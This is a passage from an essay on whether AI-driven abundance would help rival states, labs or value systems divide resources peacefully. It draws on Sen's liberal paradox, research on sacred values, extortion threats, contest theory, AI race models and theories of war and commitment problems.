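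The practice determines which row applies. People who become a thousand times richer won't eat a thousand times as much chicken, and they may switch to meat grown without animals. Simulated minds are more worrying because their number could grow in proportion to computing power. A believer who cares only whether blasphemy exists, not how much, suffers the same loss however rich the blasphemers are. Abundance could outweigh that loss, as with the holy site in the previous section, if the believer is willing to trade off blasphemy against wealth.

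### Sen's two readers

One compromise is to give each party a private sphere where its own choices are final, and then make any further change that everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that these two principles can contradict each other.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. The worst outcome for Lewd is that nobody reads it. A society that wants to respect both principles has to rank the three outcomes as follows:

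1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. Lewd wants to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business. Prude doesn't want to, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The rankings go round in a circle. Whichever outcome society chooses, one of the two principles ranks another outcome above it.

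Under the general theorem, no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, always follow a unanimous preference, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) points out that this result needs fewer assumptions than Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about voting, and applies it to people who train an AI model by rating its answers. Rivals therefore couldn't escape the problem by training a shared AI on both sides' judgments and letting it decide.

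Paretotopia is still possible under Sen's result, since Prude and Lewd could both be far better off than today no matter who reads the book. But a treaty can't both guarantee each side full control of its own affairs and promise to make every available Pareto improvement, because some of those improvements require each side to give up something at home. For example, a secular government might be willing to ban blasphemy if its religious rival closed its religious schools, and the rival might be willing to close them if that ended the blasphemy. Each would keep its own practice if left alone, even though both governments would prefer the swap.

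Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the circle can arise only when people have preferences about each other's choices. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on rules than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. Such respect would also solve the rivals' problem, but asking for it amounts to asking them to drop the value conflict.

### Trading rights away, and other replies

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people should be free to waive their rights. Prude and Lewd could then sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) defends this solution and cites Russell Hardin and Brian Barry, who both see the freedom to make such bargains as part of liberalism.

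Sen objected that under Gibbard's rule, personal rights give way whenever they conflict with what both people want, even if what they want is to meddle. Chang answers that each person has chosen to put meddling first, and that stopping them would be paternalistic. This is convincing for two adults deciding who reads a novel. It is less convincing for the two governments, because Gibbard's reply is about people trading their own rights, and the people who would lose their schools or their freedom to blaspheme under such a treaty are often not the ones signing it and may never have agreed to the swap.

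Sen also observed that Lewd couldn't make sure Prude would read the book. Chang treats this as a practical difficulty that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good. But practical difficulties can determine whether rivals trade at all, and abundance may add to them. Prude can keep the book from Lewd by holding on to the only copy, but once everyone can have a copy, Prude has to trust Lewd's promise not to read one in secret.

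Robert Nozick did the opposite and put rights first. People exercise their rights as they like, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. *Rights* (Sugden, 1993) reviews a debate about a similar idea, that a right is a rule about who may choose rather than a ranking of outcomes. If Lewd's right is just permission to pick up the book, the circle of rankings disappears. But Lewd still reads it, and both people still wish Prude had read it instead.

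Another option is to ignore "external preferences", which concern how other people live. Chang illustrates the case for this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, adding up everyone's satisfaction could favour removing the minority. Following Ronald Dworkin, Chang would leave such preferences out when measuring social welfare, but would still let people act on them in voluntary bargains.

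An opponent of animal farming would reject the comparison with the prejudiced majority, because they want to protect the animals and think that what happens on a farm is no more private than an assault inside a house. The dispute is over who counts as a victim, so a rule that protects private spheres can't settle it. Both sides could accept the rule and still disagree about whether it covers farms or computers that run suffering minds.

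*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) argues, more optimistically, that clashes of Sen's kind, such as the dispute over the book, will be rare and do little harm if the writers of a constitution choose well which actions to protect. Rivals could probably agree to protect people's choice of what to read, but they would find it much harder to agree on which minds need protection.

### Offers that make people angrier

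All these bargains assume that people will accept something in exchange for what they value. Psychologists call a value sacred if a person refuses to trade it for any amount of material benefit. According to Scientific American, Philip Tetlock calls offers to buy such values "taboo trade-offs", and people respond to them by getting angry and negotiating less flexibly.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested such offers on people in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

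All the participants opposed compromise on these issues, but some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, ruled it out no matter how much their people would gain. They made up 46 percent of the settlers on giving up land, 54 percent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80 percent of the refugees on the right of return.

Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the painful compromise. Another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession from the other side. These are four of the six deals:

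| Participants | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate, but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
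| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

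The added benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The pattern was the same among settlers, students and refugees.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by about 48 percent, and the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by 75 percent. Among refugees, the odds of joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about 48 percent. Participants didn't think these concessions made the deals more likely to work, so a better chance of peace doesn't seem to explain the change.

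The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured what people said they felt, not how they voted or fought. Some of the payments were also small. A billion dollars a year came to only about $140 per Israeli at the time, far less than a thousandfold increase in wealth. The offer of lasting peace and prosperity was much larger, and it also backfired. Ginges and colleagues expected bigger incentives to cause more outrage, but each experiment tested only one size of offer. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with American students, had led some psychologists to think that people will compromise on supposedly sacred values if they are offered enough.

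Later work extends the finding to other conflicts, but much of it comes from the same researchers. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports similar backfire effects in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. They occurred even for Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. A state could come to see its own AI programme in the same way.

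*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba. A region involved in deliberate control was less active when they made decisions about sacred values than about other values, which is consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that such studies chose people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to other people. An independent replication of the 2007 experiments with much larger offers would be better evidence than another scan.

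### Why wealth may not buy a settlement

A plan that offers people a richer future in return for giving up a sacred value could harden the opposition it needs to overcome. It might still win over non-absolutists, who made up more than half of the settlers. But absolutists can matter politically even as a minority. Ginges and colleagues cite the 2006 Palestinian election, in which Hamas won 57 percent of the seats after beating Fatah by only 44 to 41 percent of the popular vote.

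Rivals could reduce this danger by negotiating over resources and values separately. The experiments tested benefits offered in return for compromising on a sacred value. A fair share of resources without that condition may cause less offence, although the 2007 study didn't test this. Postponement has a similar advantage because it lets each side keep its claim, as the Antarctic Treaty does. But people who object to a present wrong may see waiting as a compromise too.

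The researchers also interviewed people close to the two leaderships. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, and that "then we can talk about negotiating" the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said that a deal would be possible once Israelis felt that Hamas had recognised their right to exist as a Jewish state. An apology or an act of recognition takes almost no resources, so making both sides a thousand times richer wouldn't make either easier to give.

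### Threatening what the other side abhors

Someone who reveals what they most hate also shows their rivals what to threaten. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If Bob agrees, his resources go to projects he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, unlike someone who has made a moral trade, he is likely to think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

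The unbreakable contracts that could make moral trade easier could also make extortion easier. In Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that groups might bind themselves to carry out threats, or alter their own minds so that they would. Either would make their threats more credible, because they couldn't back down.

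If Alice's threat works, she never has to carry it out. Bob could also discourage threats by committing never to give in, since Alice would then gain nothing by making one. The worst case is that Alice commits to carrying out her threat and Bob commits to refusing before either learns what the other has done.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if threats were rarely carried out, they could destroy most of the future's value. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good things, or the same resources can produce more bad than good. Suppose Bob thinks a galaxy full of what he abhors is 99 times as bad as a good galaxy is good. If executed threats take up 1 percent of all galaxies, they cancel out the value of the other 99 percent. If they took up a large part of the universe, much of its value could disappear even on a view that weighs good and bad equally.

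Abundance can make this worse for someone who thinks the value of good things is capped but the disvalue of bad things is not. Suppose good things can add at most 100 points, 1,000 units of resources are enough to reach that cap, and every unit spent on carrying out threats subtracts a point. If 0.1 percent of resources go on threats, 1,000 units give a score of 99. With a million units, 1,000 go on threats and the score is minus 900. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap, provided the bad doesn't count for much more than the good. Small losses to threats then leave more than enough good to reach the cap.

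This reasoning shows how much damage rare threats could do, but not how likely they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no estimate and say they haven't studied the subject in depth. They note that little public research exists, partly because people fear that spreading it would encourage threats. They also warn that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people even if no threat is carried out.

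### Buying a ban where it is cheap

In many conflicts over conduct, one side cares a great deal and the other hardly at all. Forethought gives the welfare of digital beings as an example. Most people might not care about it, but if they would give up little by treating such beings well, a minority that does care could persuade them to do so in exchange for something else.

A can gain a great deal by paying B to give up the practice. In the worst case in the first table, A should fight at any odds because the practice grows in proportion to B's wealth. Suppose giving it up would take 1 percent of B's resources, and A made up the loss. After an equal split of the thousandfold total, A would hand over 5 of its 500 units. Its break-even probability would then be about 92 percent, almost the same as if it had never cared about B's conduct. A slightly larger payment would leave B better off too.

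Such payments could backfire if B's people regard the practice as sacred. An exchange of prohibitions may be easier for them to accept. B could ban cruelty to simulated minds everywhere, and A could ban the desecration of B's holy places. Each side would concede something about its own conduct, which is closer to the symbolic offers in the 2007 experiments than to the cash offers.

B may also exaggerate how much it wants to continue the practice, or expand it so that A pays more to stop it, and the trade then starts to look like extortion. A can reduce this risk by agreeing on the ban before the practice is common. For example, nobody yet runs suffering simulated minds on a galactic scale, so B would give up no existing industry and could hardly demand much compensation. This is another reason to settle some value conflicts early.

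A ban on carrying out threats would be especially valuable, because it would make people with very different values safer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such threats are worth preventing even if that requires large sacrifices. But they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably stopped the threats, or that such a system would last. A group that expects to gain from extortion has a reason to refuse. Any ban on abuses of simulated minds would also require a way to inspect what other people's computers are running, which states with military secrets would resist.

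Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority could prohibit things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. In his summary, MacAskill compares this to the laws in most rich countries against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on some of the best experiences money can buy. Rivals could guard against this by requiring the consent of the people a ban would restrict, with compensation if they want it. Someone who runs cruel simulations out of indifference would accept a ban on these terms, but someone who believes that a god commands the practice would not.

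## Does a larger prize calm rivals or make them compete harder?

If advanced AI made total resources a thousand times larger, half of them might be all a rival could want, but the whole would be the largest prize anyone has ever competed for. A fair division would have to hold even though each rival would be tempted to try to take everything.

Economists study this temptation with contest theory. In a simple contest of the kind Gordon Tullock described in 1980, two rivals spend effort x and y to win a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A can expect to gain

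V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)². A should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which means V × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1. Evenly matched rivals choose the same effort, so x = y and the equation gives x = V ÷ 4.

Each side spends a quarter of the prize, so the contest uses up half of it. If the prize becomes a thousand times larger, so does the effort. Splitting the prize peacefully would give each side twice as much, but that is true whatever the prize's size, so abundance gives them no new reason to stop competing.

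### What could reverse the result

Rivals' effort rises in proportion to the size of the prize only if they value a prize a thousand times larger a thousand times as much. Suppose instead that two rivals value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Each has 0.5 today, as in Drexler's two-party model, and can spend part of it on the contest. They care equally about how well they live today and after the expansion. The table gives the share of today's resources each would spend.

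| How value rises with resources | Loser keeps 10%, total grows by 50% | Loser keeps 10%, total grows 1,000-fold | Loser stays at 0.5, total grows by 50% | Loser stays at 0.5, total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | everything | 25% | everything |
| Logarithmic | 35% | 35% | 15% | 66% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 33% | 0.1% | 10% | 17% |

With logarithmic values, the gap between having 90 percent and having 10 percent is worth the same whatever the total, so effort stays at 35 percent. With a relative risk aversion of 2, effort almost disappears as the prize grows, because even the loser then has nearly everything it wants. But diminishing returns reduce effort only if losing still leaves a rival much richer. If the loser gets none of the growth, a larger prize increases effort under all three curves.

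Shared danger limits effort in a different way. Suppose the only drawback of effort is that each unit adds the same small risk of a disaster that destroys everything for all rivals. If the winner takes the whole prize and each rival values resources in proportion to their amount, two rivals keep adding effort until the chance of disaster is 63 percent, however large the prize is. Making each unit of effort safer doesn't lower that chance, because the rivals respond by adding more effort. With three rivals, the chance is 86 percent.

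A larger prize does reduce the risk of disaster when the loser keeps a share and returns diminish. If the loser keeps 10 percent and a disaster puts both sides back at 0.5, the risk for rivals with logarithmic values falls from 46 percent with a tenfold expansion to 16 percent with a thousandfold one. For rivals with linear values, it falls only from 59 to 55 percent.

If any attempt to seize the prize would wreck the expansion, neither side gains by trying, and a larger prize is a better reason to keep the peace. More often, one side could take most of the total if the other gave way, and only a fight between them would wreck the expansion. The table shows what A gains in each case on the logarithmic scale.

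| What the rivals do | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Both share equally | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Only A grabs 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Only B grabs 90% | −1.20 | 5.30 |
| Both grab and wreck the growth | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller expansion, A does better by grabbing, whether B shares or grabs. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides grab and both end up worse off than if they had shared. In the larger expansion, A should still grab if it expects B to share, but should give way if it expects B to grab. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once the total grows more than fivefold, because a tenth of the total is then more than A started with.

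Abundance therefore makes a fight much less attractive, but it also gives each side a reason to convince the other that it will never back down. If neither succeeds and each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between grabbing and holding back, the chance that both grab at once is 21 percent for a tenfold expansion and 1 percent for a thousandfold one.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by exploiting a company that cooperates, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. Abundance increases the gains from mutual cooperation and the losses from failing to cooperate, but it can also increase what a company gains by exploiting the others.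 Askell and colleagues add that trust makes cooperation less likely in games like chicken, because a driver who is sure the other will swerve does better by driving straight.

### Models of AI races

The formal study of AI races largely starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The paper models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, but the probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

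If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If the result is below zero, the teams take full care and there is no disaster. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 75 percent at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and zero at 0.25 or below. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 90 percent.

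The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula, so abundance can change the probability of disaster only by changing e, the enmity between the teams. If the two teams have logarithmic values and the loser keeps 10 percent, e is about 0.76 for a tenfold expansion and 0.29 for a thousandfold one. Moving from the smaller expansion to the larger lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 15 percent. But a team that considers its rival's values as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1, however rich it would be if it lost. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe people who would rather wreck the future than let their opponents shape it.

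In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model rivals that react to each other. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances by itself at a constant speed g, which is below 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

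The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If both firms start level with the safety research, there are three possibilities:

| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but no lasting slowdown |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Keeping pace with safety, but not all-out racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is the extra growth one firm gets by racing when its rival will race regardless. If profit grows at rate 2 with a firm's own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.75, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too.

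If all profits were a thousand times larger, neither limit would change. Both limits rise if profit climbs more steeply with each step in capability, so the danger must be greater before the firms hold back. An AI boom in which each advance raises profit by more than the last could therefore make restraint harder to sustain. Faster progress on safety and greater patience make restraint easier.

Secrecy can also undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see their rivals' internal AI development only after a fixed delay. If the danger is high, a slowdown can last regardless of the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, it can last only if the delay is short, because a firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead before its rival responds. It can't last at all if the danger is low. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on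 unreleased systems.

By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 0.5, learning everyone's ability raises the probability of disaster from 75 to 83 percent. The results differ because teams that choose their level of care only once can't punish cheating, so a leader who learns that its rival is close behind takes more risks. Governments and companies can usually respond over months or years, which favours openness, unless the race is too short for them to react.

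Unlike those two models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a separate prize for the winner. Three labs each choose a fixed fraction of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Their race begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, every lab keeps its own stake and one also wins a commercial prize, with better odds for labs that finish early.

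| How the labs set their speed | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself, and speed helps to win the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each chooses for itself, and luck alone decides the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value | 69 months | 6% |

Even when luck decides the prize, the labs go somewhat too fast, because a catastrophe would hurt all three but each counts only its own loss. Racing for the prize makes this much worse. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule.

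These figures assume the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. The chance of catastrophe in a race would be 49 percent if the prize made up a quarter of the total and 81 percent if it made up three-quarters. If abundance multiplied both the prize and the labs' own stakes by a thousand, the labs would race exactly as fast as before. If it multiplied only the stakes, the prize would shrink to about 0.1 percent of the total, and the labs would behave almost as if luck decided who won. If it multiplied only the prize, they would race as fast as they could.

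Gan also considers a case in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would be less effective because labs would delay some results, keep others secret, and worry about foreign rivals reading them. Restraint by one lab also does less, because if only one of the three slows to the common pace, the others still race and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent.

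These numbers illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set how strongly the prize motivates labs so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. In a version where the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent. The share of the gap due to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. In the main scenario, it is 91 percent if Gan first removes the contest, and 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count the full harm from its own research.

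### How well firms stand in for value systems

The firms in the two 2026 models have linear values, meaning they value every dollar equally. This suits a company with many shareholders, but it means the models can't test whether diminishing returns would calm a rival. The firms are therefore a better model of a movement with linear values than of a government that values each extra dollar less than the last.

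Firms also lack some human motives. A firm in these models counts a catastrophe only as lost profit, but most people would also care about the deaths. Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit, which they don't find plausible, in order to show "a kind of 'worst case scenario'". They expect other motives to favour caution nearly always. That seems reasonable for a company's employees but doubtful for rivals with opposed values. A firm doesn't mind if its competitor gets rich, provided its own profits are safe, and it can sell itself to the competitor if it falls behind. But someone who believes that the other side's victory would corrupt humanity forever has an additional reason to race.

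### When new wealth brings violence

Evidence on how real armed groups respond to a larger prize comes mostly from changes in commodity prices. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas studied the civil war in Colombia and the country's two largest exports, coffee and oil. World markets largely determine the price of both, so Dube and Vargas could compare districts that produced a lot of coffee or oil with other districts.

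Coffee prices fell sharply between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that the fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more casualties in the average coffee-growing district than in districts without coffee. Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14 percent in the average oil-producing district.

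Income from coffee and oil reaches people differently. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher price raises wages, and a young man gives up more if he leaves the farm to join an armed group. An oil field needs few workers, and much of the income goes to whoever owns it or controls the local budget. A higher oil price therefore gives armed groups more to steal but gives potential recruits little reason to stay home. Economists call the effect of higher wages on recruitment the opportunity cost effect, and the effect of having more to steal the rapacity effect.

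Later work on minerals found more evidence of rapacity. In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), Nicolas Berman and colleagues matched the locations of mines for 14 minerals with violent events across Africa from 1997 to 2010, and estimated that rising mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in that period. Controlling a mine also helped armed groups spread the fighting to other areas. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin (2021) combined 46 natural experiments and found that higher commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, but that higher farm prices reduced it and higher prices for oil and easily looted minerals increased it.

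AI wealth looks more like oil than coffee because an economy in which AI and robots do almost all the work would need few workers, and its income would go to whoever owned or governed the machines. People could also lose their wages, which would leave them with less to give up by fighting. Governments could counteract this by paying everyone a large, secure income, but factions could also fight over an income that depends on the government's goodwill.

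AI wealth may be harder to seize by force than oil. An oil field is still there after a battle, but an attacker who captures a data centre needs electricity, spare parts and people who know how to run it, and a major war could destroy the supply chain for its chips. Invasion is also often unnecessary, because someone can copy a trained AI model without taking it from its owner. These features make open war less rewarding, but they don't prevent a government or company from taking control from inside without damaging the machines.

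The price changes in these studies were tiny compared with a thousandfold expansion, and the fighters were mostly poor. A guerrilla who becomes a thousand times richer may no longer need an oil field, so we can learn almost nothing about such a world from the size of the effects. Their direction is more useful, at least for the early years of an expansion, when people are still poor and new wealth is already accumulating in a few places. Neither effect is a good guide to how a great power would behave, because it can raise its soldiers' pay to match rising wages.

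### Growth and the belief that others' gains are losses

Rivals can also compete harder than their situation requires because they expect the other side's gain to be their loss. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether one side gains at the other's expense in relations between citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too, which suggests that zero-sum thinking is a general outlook.

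Family history helps predict zero-sum thinking. It was less common among Americans whose families had moved up the income ladder and among immigrants and their children, and more common among people with enslaved ancestors. The income finding is weaker evidence that abundance would reduce zero-sum thinking than it seems, because the survey measured each family's rank relative to other households, and growth can't raise everyone's rank.

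A second analysis, covering 72 countries, is more relevant. Chinoy and colleagues found that people who had experienced more economic growth in their first 20 years were less inclined to zero-sum thinking later. They accounted for differences between countries and between birth years, so the result doesn't simply reflect a contrast between rich and poor nations. It is still a correlation based on a single survey question, and nobody asked the respondents whether they would support a war. Zero-sum thinkers in the United States were more likely to favour redistribution and limits on immigration, but supporting those policies is very different from trying to seize the future.

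If growth makes people less prone to zero-sum thinking, it could help rivals believe in the shared gains that Drexler's argument needs them to foresee. But growth alone has not been enough to keep the peace. The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, and both world wars happened in that period. The survey result also reflects ordinary growth rates, so it can't show how a thousandfold expansion would change people's outlook, especially if most of the gains went to others.

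The effect could also come too late. Chinoy and colleagues warn that zero-sum thinking can outlast the conditions that produced it, and they leave open whether shorter experiences within a person's own life can change it. Even if a thousandfold expansion took twenty-five years, the leaders who had to agree on shares at the start would all have grown up before it began.

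## Can rivals trust a promise to share while power is shifting?

Suppose the leaders of two rival states both believe AI will bring abundance, and each would be content with half. Each still needs to know that its state will get that half in twenty years, when one state may be far stronger than the other. No court can enforce a deal between the United States and China, so each would have to rely on the other still having an interest in keeping its word.

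### Why rivals may fight when a better deal exists

War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division would usually leave both sides better off than they can expect to be after fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

In Fearon's example, two states are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each side can expect $30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose state A would beat state B with probability p, and war would cost A a fraction c of the stake and B a fraction d. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c and p + d. Such a range always exists if war is costly, the stake is divisible and neither side likes gambling.

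Abundance widens the bargaining range when returns diminish and a fight would endanger the growth, as in the two-party model, where evenly matched rivals had about 96 percent of the thousandfold total to bargain over. A larger prize alone may not widen it. If the stake were $100,000 and war still cost each side $20, war would be worth $49,980 to each, and the range would shrink from 40 percent of the stake to 0.04 percent. If war instead destroyed a fifth of whatever was at stake, the range would be the middle fifth for a prize of any size.

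Rivals can fail to reach a good deal because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians wouldn't have believed Japan if it had told them, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan. Leaders can show they are serious by mobilising troops, but this can cause the war they hope to avoid.

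In the $100 example, suppose one side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 50 percent chance. The first will demand at least $70 and the second at least $30, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Abundance helps. Suppose the total is about to grow a thousandfold, both sides value resources logarithmically, and a failed grab would wreck the growth. Then even two rivals who are both 90 percent sure of winning would each settle for about 43 percent.

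Some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as who sits on a throne or who controls the first AI that can outthink everyone. Fearon doubts that this often explains a war, because the side that gives way can usually take something else in return. Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is wasteful even when a stake can't be divided. If one side has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw may refuse to accept it and fight anyway.

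### Why a declining side may attack

Suppose A is growing stronger and promises B half of everything forever. Once A is strong enough, it can demand new terms, and B will have to accept them or fight a war it will probably lose. B can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to B even if A is sincere. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because nobody could make one of them keep it later. B may do better to attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because the declining state, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

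German leaders in 1914 had such a fear about Russia, whose military power was growing. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

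Powell shows how large a shift in power has to be. Two states divide a total of 1 in every round of bargaining, and war destroys a fraction d of everything from then on. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers war when

(fall in its chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20 percent, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 10 percent, 11 points is enough, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Multiplying the total by a thousand changes none of these figures. The fall has to happen between one round of bargaining and the next, so the speed of the shift matters. When war would destroy 20 percent, four separate falls of 10 points wouldn't meet the condition, because the two sides could adjust the terms after each one. Rapid progress in AI could leave them no time to make those adjustments.

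Powell's states value resources linearly, so we can ask whether diminishing returns would let the agreement hold. Suppose total resources are about to grow a thousandfold and B's values are logarithmic. B would have an even chance of winning today, but its chance will soon fall to 10 percent. As before, the winner takes 90 percent of the total. The table gives B's prospects in units of resources.

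| | A failed grab wrecks the growth | A failed grab destroys nothing and the loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|
| What attacking today is worth to B | 21 | 300 |
| The most A would leave B later rather than fight | 575 | 278 |
| The least B would accept later rather than fight | 1 | 125 |

If fighting destroys nothing, B should attack today, because even the best terms A would have reason to keep are worth less to B than the gamble of fighting. This is true however large the total is.

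If a failed attack would wreck the growth, whether B should attack depends on who can set the terms later. B should keep the peace if it expects more than 21 units. But if A can dictate the terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, B will end up with about 1 unit. B should then attack, even though 1 unit is twice what it has today and this future is a Pareto improvement on the present.

A could try to pay B in advance, but in an expansion nearly all the wealth lies in the future. A now holds only 0.5 units, far less than the hundreds B might lose. A could make a better offer by giving up part of the source of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Similarly, a country that leads in AI could share its chips and models to prevent a dangerous gap from opening.

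### How a small lead could grow

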